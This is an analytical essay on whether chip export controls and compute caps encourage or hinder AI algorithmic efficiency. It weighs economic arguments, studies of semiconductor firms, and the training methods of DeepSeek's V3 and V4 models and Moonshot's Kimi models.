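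Scarcity encourages the search for better methods if each tenfold increase in compute is worth less than the one before, because better methods then make additional chips less valuable. It discourages the search if each increase is worth more, for instance because models are starting to replace skilled staff, since better methods then make chips more valuable. Leading labs have bought far more chips as their methods have improved, which best fits the second case, although growing demand for AI would also explain it.

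### Why a lab with plenty of chips might leave savings unclaimed

Stein-Perlman suspects that labs able to find more efficient methods under a cap would already be finding them, and the same doubt applies to export controls. Acemoglu gives a formal version of this argument, in which competing firms that choose their own technology and bear its full cost already use whatever maximises their output after costs. When an input becomes scarce, they may switch to another technology, but a small switch of this kind would not have increased their output after costs before the shortage.

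Large labs also have more to gain from saving compute. Suppose an efficiency project costs $30 million in salaries and reduces the compute a lab needs by a tenth. A lab that spends $2 billion a year on compute saves $200 million, so it has reason to do the project even without scarcity. A lab that spends $200 million saves only $20 million, so it would turn the project down. If an export control then prevents the smaller lab from buying more chips, the lab may value each unit of compute at twice the market price. The saving would then be worth $40 million to the lab, and it would go ahead with the project.

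Lin and Heim make a similar argument in The Wire China. They write that American labs constantly improve performance within fixed compute budgets, and give Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as an example. They also note that American labs may have made discoveries like DeepSeek's and kept them private, so a Chinese lab may be the first to publish a method without being the first to find it. If having less compute produced better innovation, they add, startups with little compute would lead in AI. This last argument is weaker, because startups also have less money and fewer staff, and they could be unusually good at saving compute without building the best models.

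Still, a rich lab might miss a worthwhile saving for several reasons:

- Its best researchers have limited time. The real cost of an efficiency project is whatever else they would have achieved, which may be much more than their salaries. While a lab can double its compute by buying chips, a project that would save half of it may have to wait.
- A lab may not capture the full benefit of its discoveries, because rivals learn of them from papers or from staff who change jobs. Acemoglu's proof does not hold when firms benefit from one another's technology, and in that case pressure to innovate could produce a real gain for everyone.
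- Managers may settle for methods that are good enough until something forces them to look again. Newell and colleagues suggest that a model of this kind could explain how a shock raises the overall rate of innovation, though they did not find such an effect in appliances.

For any of these reasons, a restricted lab could discover something that richer labs had passed over, but the reasons don't make it likely that the lab will do better overall, because scarcity also reduces the number of ideas it can try.

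### Firms affected by chip controls

Most research on how companies responded to the controls concerns companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment, so it does not settle whether scarcity makes inventors save compute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article by Abiri (2025), cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls increased research spending and patent filings more than the others did. Abiri takes this to suggest that the controls strengthened competitive capabilities. A reader could easily assume that the thirty companies are Chinese, because the passage comes between a description of how Chinese firms adapted to the controls and a claim that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods.

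They are companies from the United States and allied countries. CSIS published the original study, Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, in November 2024. It covers the members of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index, as of September 2024. These companies had lost some customers, whereas a Chinese lab under the controls loses an input. In Acemoglu's terms, the companies' market shrank, which should reduce their incentive to innovate. The study tests whether it did.

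Schumacher sorted the companies by what their managers had told investors. One group was affected by the US restrictions of May 2019 on sales to the Chinese company Huawei, another was affected by the chip controls of October 2022, and the rest formed the comparison group. Two companies belonged to both affected groups. He compared each group's research spending and patent filings in the two years before and after each measure, giving large and small companies equal weight.

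| Measure | Outcome | Affected companies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei restrictions, 2019 | Research spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei restrictions, 2019 | Patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Research spending | +68% | +27% |

The study has no patent figures for the 2022 controls, because patent offices publish applications only after about 18 months. Its introduction nevertheless says that the companies affected by those controls filed more patent applications.

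The affected suppliers did not cut research in the two years after either measure, but the comparison cannot show that the 2022 controls caused the faster growth. The companies affected in 2022 were the ones supplying the AI boom, while many in the comparison group sold other kinds of chip. The boom alone could account for the 41-percentage-point gap, and CSIS offers it as an explanation, along with government subsidies. A better comparison group would be sellers of AI chips that did little business in China. Choosing companies from the index as it stood in 2024 may also have favoured those that had done well since the controls began.

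This problem affects the 2019 comparison less, because the AI boom had hardly begun. That comparison shows no difference in research spending and a modest difference in patents, which could be due to chance because each group has so few companies.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the US think tank ITIF, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about suppliers. It estimates that US firms would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China, and argues that lower revenue reduces their capacity for research. The two findings can both be right, because Long models a hypothetical break much more severe than the controls that CSIS studied. A small loss of sales during a boom may leave research budgets intact even if a large loss would shrink them. Neither study measures whether companies changed what they researched, or how efficiently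 AI labs use compute.

Evidence from China has a different problem, because the effects of scarcity are hard to separate from those of government support. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a rapid shift to Chinese chips and equipment, and new work on AI chips and manufacturing. It concludes that the controls have inadvertently encouraged a more urgent and unified technological effort. Over the same period, the Chinese government invested heavily in the industry and required public bodies to buy domestic products. Those policies were partly a response to the controls, so their effects count among the consequences of the controls. But they do not show that scarcity by itself makes engineers more inventive, because subsidies and guaranteed customers would have encouraged the same work even if foreign chips had remained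 available.

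## Whether finding efficient methods itself needs large compute

A lab with fewer chips has more reason to look for efficient methods, but it can run fewer experiments to find them. Researchers test most ideas by training models with and without a change and comparing the results. Together, these experiments take far more compute than training the models that labs release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that this was also true of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies can learn from what larger labs release, but according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, they still use much more compute for experiments than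 for final runs.

### Researchers and experiments as inputs

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one of this form:

yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(C, R)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is the compute available for experiments, R is researchers' labour, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together, and it depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, a concept from the theory of induced innovation.

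Suppose a control cuts a lab's experiment compute to a fifth, and compute and labour have equal weight in F.

| σ | Research effort after the cut | Researchers needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 52% | 2.4 times as many |
| 1 | 45% | 5 times as many |
| 0.5 (complements) | 33% | no number is enough; the most the lab can reach is 40% |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 20% | extra researchers add nothing |

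If compute and labour are complements, researchers eventually have to test each idea on a lot of chips, so hiring more of them mainly produces more untested ideas.

The slowdown in efficiency growth may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues use rough estimates in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, which implies that doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. If a control cut a lab's effort once, to 45% of its previous level, and its compute and staff then grew as fast as before, its efficiency would settle at 45% of what it would have been, or about nine months behind. A limit that stopped compute from growing would have a more lasting effect. With σ at 1 and staff still tripling each year, efficiency would eventually grow only about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

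### An estimate for a fivefold cut

A participant in a forum discussion of export controls estimated that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if humans do the research, and about 3.5 if AI systems do all of it.

The first figure is based on the assumptions that the number and quality of researchers stay the same and that progress is proportional to the square root of compute. A fivefold difference in compute therefore changes progress by a factor of about 2.2. Survey answers collected for the AI 2027 scenario imply an exponent of 0.43 rather than 0.5, which gives a factor of 2.

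When AI systems do the research, a cut in compute also reduces the number of researchers. The estimate assumes that this matters less than the loss of experiments, because many researchers working in parallel are less useful than a few faster ones. The loss of AI researchers adds 0.25 to the exponent, raising it to 0.75, so a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3. The participant rounded this up to 3.5 because they expected experiments to matter more once research is automated, and they expected scarce compute to slow the AI researchers a little as well. The slowdown would be smaller if data from outside the lab were the main constraint.

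These exponents are judgements, but they can be roughly checked against labs' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, its spending on each input is proportional to that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute were the rest of the cost, its exponent would be two thirds, and a fivefold cut in compute would reduce research effort 2.9-fold even with human researchers.

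Labs are also moving towards automating research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The estimate for a fivefold cut assumes that σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, labs should have used much more compute per researcher as a result.

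They did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58. But Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Suppose a lab's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. The lab has ten times the compute for experiments but can run no more of them at full size. This measure gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the inputs are perfect complements.

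The data cannot show which estimate is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The higher estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowers the estimate to 0.89, which implies that compute and labour are complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, still leaves open the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour.

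Labs could test whether finding efficient methods needs large compute by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

By the second measure, if an export control cuts the compute for a lab's experiments and for its largest training run by the same factor, the lab can still run as many experiments close to the size of its new largest run as it could before at the old size. It could keep finding methods that suit its smaller models at the same rate, but it could not find out which methods work at the size its foreign rivals have reached.

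### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett looked up the experiments behind 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many needed little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Strict caps set at either the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations.

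Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training compute, because they perform the same calculations more efficiently and researchers did not have to train a model to check the results. Some still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A tight limit on chips would have blocked ZeRO, even though a cap on total operations would have allowed it.

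The compute needed for a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that needed the least. That is much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025, and Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

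That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. The figures come from the experiments in each innovation's first paper, so they leave out failed ideas, unpublished trials, later tests on larger models and the private work of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier. Most importantly, the count gives every innovation equal weight. The transformer took little compute to discover, but most of its benefit came later, when labs used it in much larger models.

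### Methods that need scale to pay off

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations by how their benefits change with compute. Compute-independent methods give similar benefits in small and large training runs, while compute-dependent methods help a lot in large runs but help little, or do harm, in small ones. They classified seven methods and used earlier papers to estimate the gain from each. A gain of 2 means that a method halves the compute needed for a given performance, and a gain below 1 means that it increases the compute needed. They then tested five of the seven on small language models with 50 million and 110 million parameters.

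| Method | Class | Gain from earlier papers | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
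| Rotary embeddings (record the order of words) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network stable) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention saves time without saving operations. It cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

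Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls cannot stop progress, because compute-independent methods work even in small models, but that controls can slow the largest advances, which are mostly compute-dependent. The literature estimates support this conclusion better than the experiments do. The combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these methods may not be independent of scale. The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model but, by the reported gains, did not break even in either model.

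Those last figures also conflict with the paper's other results. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The tests were also short. They ran for 50,000 training steps, while a full run of the standard model takes about 600,000.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by combining the gains from individual innovations. The innovations they tested in small models gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Including other innovations, with gains taken from the literature, brought the total to about 76-fold.

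They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency from the first transformers alone. A further 3.7-fold gain comes from Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 finding that developers should increase training data as fast as model size.

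The total, including the smaller innovations, is about 3,360. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore have come from using these two innovations in ever larger training runs.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), judged scale-dependent progress to be negligible. It inferred this from statistical fits to published models, which differ in many other ways, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared designs directly. Their weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the main result depends on a trend continuing over about five more orders of magnitude. If the measured difference between the trends is off by a quarter in either direction, the two innovations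 still account for most of the gain.

If this is right, a cap on the size of training runs also holds back algorithmic efficiency. The earlier example of a three-year cap assumed that efficiency would triple each year in the permitted models and that the jump at the end would come entirely from chips. Suppose instead that a method found during the cap doubles efficiency at the permitted size and multiplies it by 6 in a run 27 times larger. When the cap ends, effective compute would jump from 2 to 162 times the permitted compute, a factor of 81 instead of 27. But researchers under the cap could miss such a method, as Stein-Perlman warned.

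### How fast efficiency improves, and how much of it is data

Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress agree less than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, but Epoch AI collected estimates whose error ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Studies also cover different training stages and model sizes.

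Better training data may matter more than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took a published model design and a public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer designs only 3.7-fold. The yearly rate for both together was much lower than most other estimates:

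| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text | about 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | about 10-fold (probably between 2 and 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Individual methods, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models | 1.6-fold |

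Patel and Han do not conclude that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that does not show up in a test on small models. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

Some data improvements depend on large amounts of compute that the estimates leave out. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT using 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so BERT had to be trained first.

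### What a compute limit would leave untouched

Some discoveries take so little compute that no realistic limit would prevent them. Researchers can rewrite a calculation to run faster and confirm on a few chips that the result is the same. They can also find changes to a model's design that help at every size, although Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes they tested together improve efficiency by less than a factor of 10.

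Better selection of training data is probably the largest gain still available to a lab with few chips. Each of the biggest training runs in Patel and Han's study would take less than three hours on a single H100 running at full speed.

Labs with more compute have an advantage even when each experiment needs little of it. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a large lab can run far more of these experiments, especially if it automates the search.

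A compute limit mainly affects the discovery of methods that help only in models larger than it allows. Training models to reason step by step is a likely example. Epoch AI thinks it would probably have been wasted on models the size of GPT-2, yet it became very important for GPT-5. Under an export control, labs outside the restricted countries can still discover such methods, and restricted labs can copy whatever becomes public. Under a worldwide cap, nobody discovers them until the cap rises.

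Progress may depend less on scale than past experience suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Those researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Under a lasting limit they might find more of them, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent.

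## What Chinese labs invented under chip restrictions, and why

In December 2024, two years after the first US chip controls, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3, an open language model that it rated close to the best American ones. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million. As the news spread, the Nasdaq share index fell more than 3% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use compute efficiently. A week after that, Lin and Heim's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) argued that the controls had not yet had time to work.

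Both arguments depend on why Chinese labs adopted particular methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, have described their methods in enough detail to examine each one separately.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on the whole cluster. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

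This figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek points out, earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes the training of another DeepSeek model, one of the R1 series, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. If V3's final run took 10% of DeepSeek's research compute, the share Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024, all of that research compute would have cost about $56 million.

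DeepSeek's published numbers indicate that the chips it disclosed were enough for V3's final training run, though some people suspected it had used more. Training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To do this in the 2.664 million chip-hours reported for that stage, each H800 would have had to run at about 39% of its top 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large training run. DeepSeek could still have used undisclosed chips for earlier experiments.

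### Compressed memory and expert layers

To choose each new token, a language model uses information from the earlier ones through a process called attention. It keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token in the chip's memory to avoid recalculating them. In long conversations, these numbers can fill the memory and limit how many users a chip can serve. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses each token's numbers into one short list per layer. During training, the model learns to recover what it needs from the list.

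V3 also uses a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that every token uses. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

If too many tokens go to the same expert, the chips holding the other experts have to wait. Earlier designs discouraged this with a training penalty that could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers the routing scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raises the scores of underused ones.

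*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compares V3 with two models that use all their parameters for every token, one from the Chinese company Alibaba and one from Meta. The last column shows the memory figure divided by each model's number of layers.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training operations per token | Attention memory per token | Attention memory per token and layer |
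|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB | 1.2 KB |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB | 4.1 KB |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB | 4.1 KB |

V3 stores about a seventh as much per token as Llama, partly because it has half as many layers. Per layer, the compression cuts storage by a factor of about 3.6. V3 needs a tenth of Llama's training operations per token, but only 37% fewer than Qwen.

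Neither method addresses the H800's particular weakness, which is that it handles traffic between chips worse than the H100 does. Expert layers even increase that traffic. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 in the formats used for AI training, and Zhao and colleagues do not list memory among the things Nvidia cut. A general shortage of chips could still have made both methods more attractive to DeepSeek.

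But labs without a chip shortage were working on the same problems. Google researchers had built very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, and the French company Mistral released an open one in December 2023. American researchers had reduced the memory that attention uses by letting several parts of the mechanism share one set of numbers. DeepSeek improved on both techniques and had already used its versions in V2, an earlier model.

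### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory the numbers take up, but the larger rounding errors can ruin a training run.

DeepSeek reduced the errors in two ways. It scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one unusually large value would distort only the others in its group. It also moved running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms, because the chip's fast 8-bit circuits keep them to only about 14 bits of precision. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this limited precision caused errors of up to nearly 2%.

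Before using 8-bit training on V3, DeepSeek compared it with 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each. The loss differed by less than 0.25%. 8-bit training would not have made the full V3 run twice as fast, because DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision.

There is little sign that the controls caused this work. The problem with running totals affects Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including the H100s that American labs were using, so those labs had the same reason to solve it. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, and Zhao and colleagues claim only that no large open model had used it before V3. The method also needed fairly new chips, because the A100s that DeepSeek had bought before the controls cannot calculate with 8-bit numbers of this kind.

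### Fitting V3 to slower links

The controls most clearly influenced how DeepSeek moved data between chips. V3 is too large for one chip, so the chips that train it constantly exchange results. Nvidia's fast NVLink connects the eight chips in each server, and a slower network connects the servers. To comply with the US rules, Nvidia cut NVLink from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. Zhao and colleagues describe several ways DeepSeek designed V3 and its training around the H800's links.

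The first was to avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the calculation within each layer across several chips. The chips must then combine their results at every layer, which takes too long over slow links. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to train V3 without tensor parallelism.

DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe. V3's experts were spread over many servers, and moving data between them took about as long as calculating, so chips that waited for their data would have been idle about half the time. DualPipe divides the work into small pieces, and each chip calculates on one piece while data for another is being sent. If calculation and communication overlapped completely, training would take half as long. Managing the traffic occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, and DeepSeek had to store two copies of the model's parameters. According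 to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the second copy turned out to be unnecessary.

Finally, DeepSeek limited the router to sending each token to at most four servers. It had spread the 256 experts in each layer over eight servers, so without the limit, a token's eight experts could all be on different servers, and the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. The token now crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

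Avoiding tensor parallelism is the best example of a choice that the controls caused, since tensor parallelism would have been more attractive with full-speed NVLink. The evidence that they caused DualPipe and the routing limit is weaker, because both deal largely with traffic between servers, and Nvidia had not slowed that network. With H100s, NVLink would have been about nine times as fast as the network instead of four times, which would have been even more reason to send a token once to each server and distribute it there. The controls may still have contributed indirectly, by ruling out arrangements that need less traffic between servers.

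The controls also limited how many chips DeepSeek had. Its network could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000.

The methods best suited to the H800 recover performance that would otherwise be lost to its slow links between chips. They do not raise algorithmic efficiency, because they do not reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability. The same is true of 8-bit training, which makes each operation faster, and of compressed attention memory, which mainly makes models cheaper to run. Of V3's main methods, the expert layers raise algorithmic efficiency the most, and they have the longest history outside China.

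### Sparse attention and DeepSeek's 2026 models

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation, which DeepSeek introduced in September 2025. A small component called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The model then applies full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores.

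If the indexer selects 2,000 of 100,000 tokens, the compute-heavy step shrinks to 2% of its former size, although the indexer still has to score all 100,000. DeepSeek added the method to an existing model by training it further, so it did not have to train a new one from scratch.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by compressing the stored numbers of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers compress short stretches of text and read only the relevant entries, while others compress much longer stretches and read every entry. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed.

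With a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, uses 27% as many operations as V3.2 to produce each new token and 10% as much attention memory. The smaller model, V4-Flash, uses 10% as many operations and 7% as much memory. These savings apply to extremely long texts. In short texts, attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3.2, so it could need more operations than V3.2.

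Despite DeepSeek's efficiency gains, its largest model, V4-Pro, took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, judging by the parameters used per token and the number of training tokens.

DeepSeek says it developed the new attention methods to build models that can reason at length, work through many documents and carry out long tasks. American labs want such models too. A lab with few chips has an extra reason to process long texts efficiently, but no feature of these methods is as clear a sign of the chip controls' influence as V3's avoidance of tensor parallelism.

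Two other changes in V4 are better evidence of the controls' effect. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit on routing, which suggests that the limit had been a compromise rather than a lasting improvement. It also developed a new way to overlap communication with calculation in expert layers, and tested it on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The method made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. DeepSeek also reports that, with this method, slower links between chips need not reduce performance. This resembles how British inventors made Indian cotton, the available substitute, more usable.

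Reducing the compute spent on attention may also make models less capable. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that open models have fallen about six months behind the best closed ones, and that the gap began to widen when the open models' developers switched to sparse attention. The timing is weak evidence that sparse attention is responsible, because a shortage of chips could have caused the same gap.

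### Moonshot's optimizer

An optimizer adjusts a model's parameters at each training step. The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each table of parameters as a whole and evens out the changes so that a few directions do not dominate the model's learning.

Muon had worked well on small models, but *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025), by a team mostly from Moonshot, found that its advantage shrank in larger ones, partly because some parameters kept growing. The team added a standard correction that pulls parameters back towards zero, and scaled the updates to suit the shape of each table of parameters. In their tests, Muon then matched AdamW with about 52% of the training FLOP. Unlike 8-bit training or DualPipe, this is a direct gain in algorithmic efficiency.

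Moonshot added another safeguard against unstable training and used Muon to train a trillion-parameter model. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the run covered 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden rises in loss. DeepSeek later adopted Muon for most of V4.

Other researchers have found smaller gains. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a saving of 10–15% of training tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) extrapolated from its experiments to predict that Muon would do worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion parameters. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested small models. Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW won on language when both had equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time.

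That last problem should matter less in large runs, which process far more text between adjustments. Moonshot and DeepSeek chose to use Muon on models with more than a hundred times as many parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction about 7 billion parameters. Their choices don't show how much Muon saves them, though, and a factor of two looks like the upper end of the range.

The same caution applies to Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier. The gain comes from new forms of attention, sparser expert layers (16 of 896 experts for each token) and better training and data. K3 also uses a refined version of Muon. At the rate Lin and Heim cite, efficiency would rise about 2.8-fold in a year. Moonshot has kept up with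 the trend, which is an achievement for a lab short of chips, but this does not suggest that the shortage sped up its progress.

Muon began outside Moonshot, and any lab would like to halve its training compute. Chip scarcity may explain why Moonshot risked a fairly new optimizer on such a large run. If so, the controls affected which known method a lab chose and how much work it put into making it usable. Energy prices had a similar effect on some appliances.

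### Other explanations for the progress

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models, adapting them with little compute and running them efficiently after the controls began in October 2022. The theory of induced innovation predicts this shift if compute is hard to replace. But the paper reports an association and does not claim that the controls caused the shift. ChatGPT appeared the month after the controls and made using language models cheaply a priority for companies everywhere. As with Popp's patent shares, a field's share can also grow without any increase in total invention.

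DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals when it developed V3, but its supply was still large, and some of its methods may owe more to that supply than to scarcity. It had a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls started, and RAND suggests that its efficiency gains may stem from this early access. An A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the cluster had roughly one and a half times the 16-bit capacity of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, and it could have supported many experiments. Nvidia also sold H800s to China legally until October 2023.

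Brookings itself notes that China has an active black market in controlled chips and that Chinese companies can use computers in other countries. This weakens the argument that scarcity caused the inventions, because a lab that can get compute in other ways is under less pressure to save it. But these other sources don't explain V3's design, because DeepSeek would have had little reason to work so hard on the H800's links between chips if it could easily have trained the model on H100s elsewhere.

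In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3's low cost was in line with an existing trend of ordinary cost-cutting. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the previous year's leading American models, by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. Together, these factors mean that a training cost one-eighth of theirs (4 × 2) would have been normal. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, which is consistent with the few tens of millions of dollars that Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train.

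Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and supports the controls. The factors of four and two are his judgements. If costs had fallen only threefold a year, the trend would explain a sixfold difference, and V3 would have been slightly ahead of the trend. Even so, most of the apparent leap disappears once the comparison allows for the year that had passed. Amodei thought the novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

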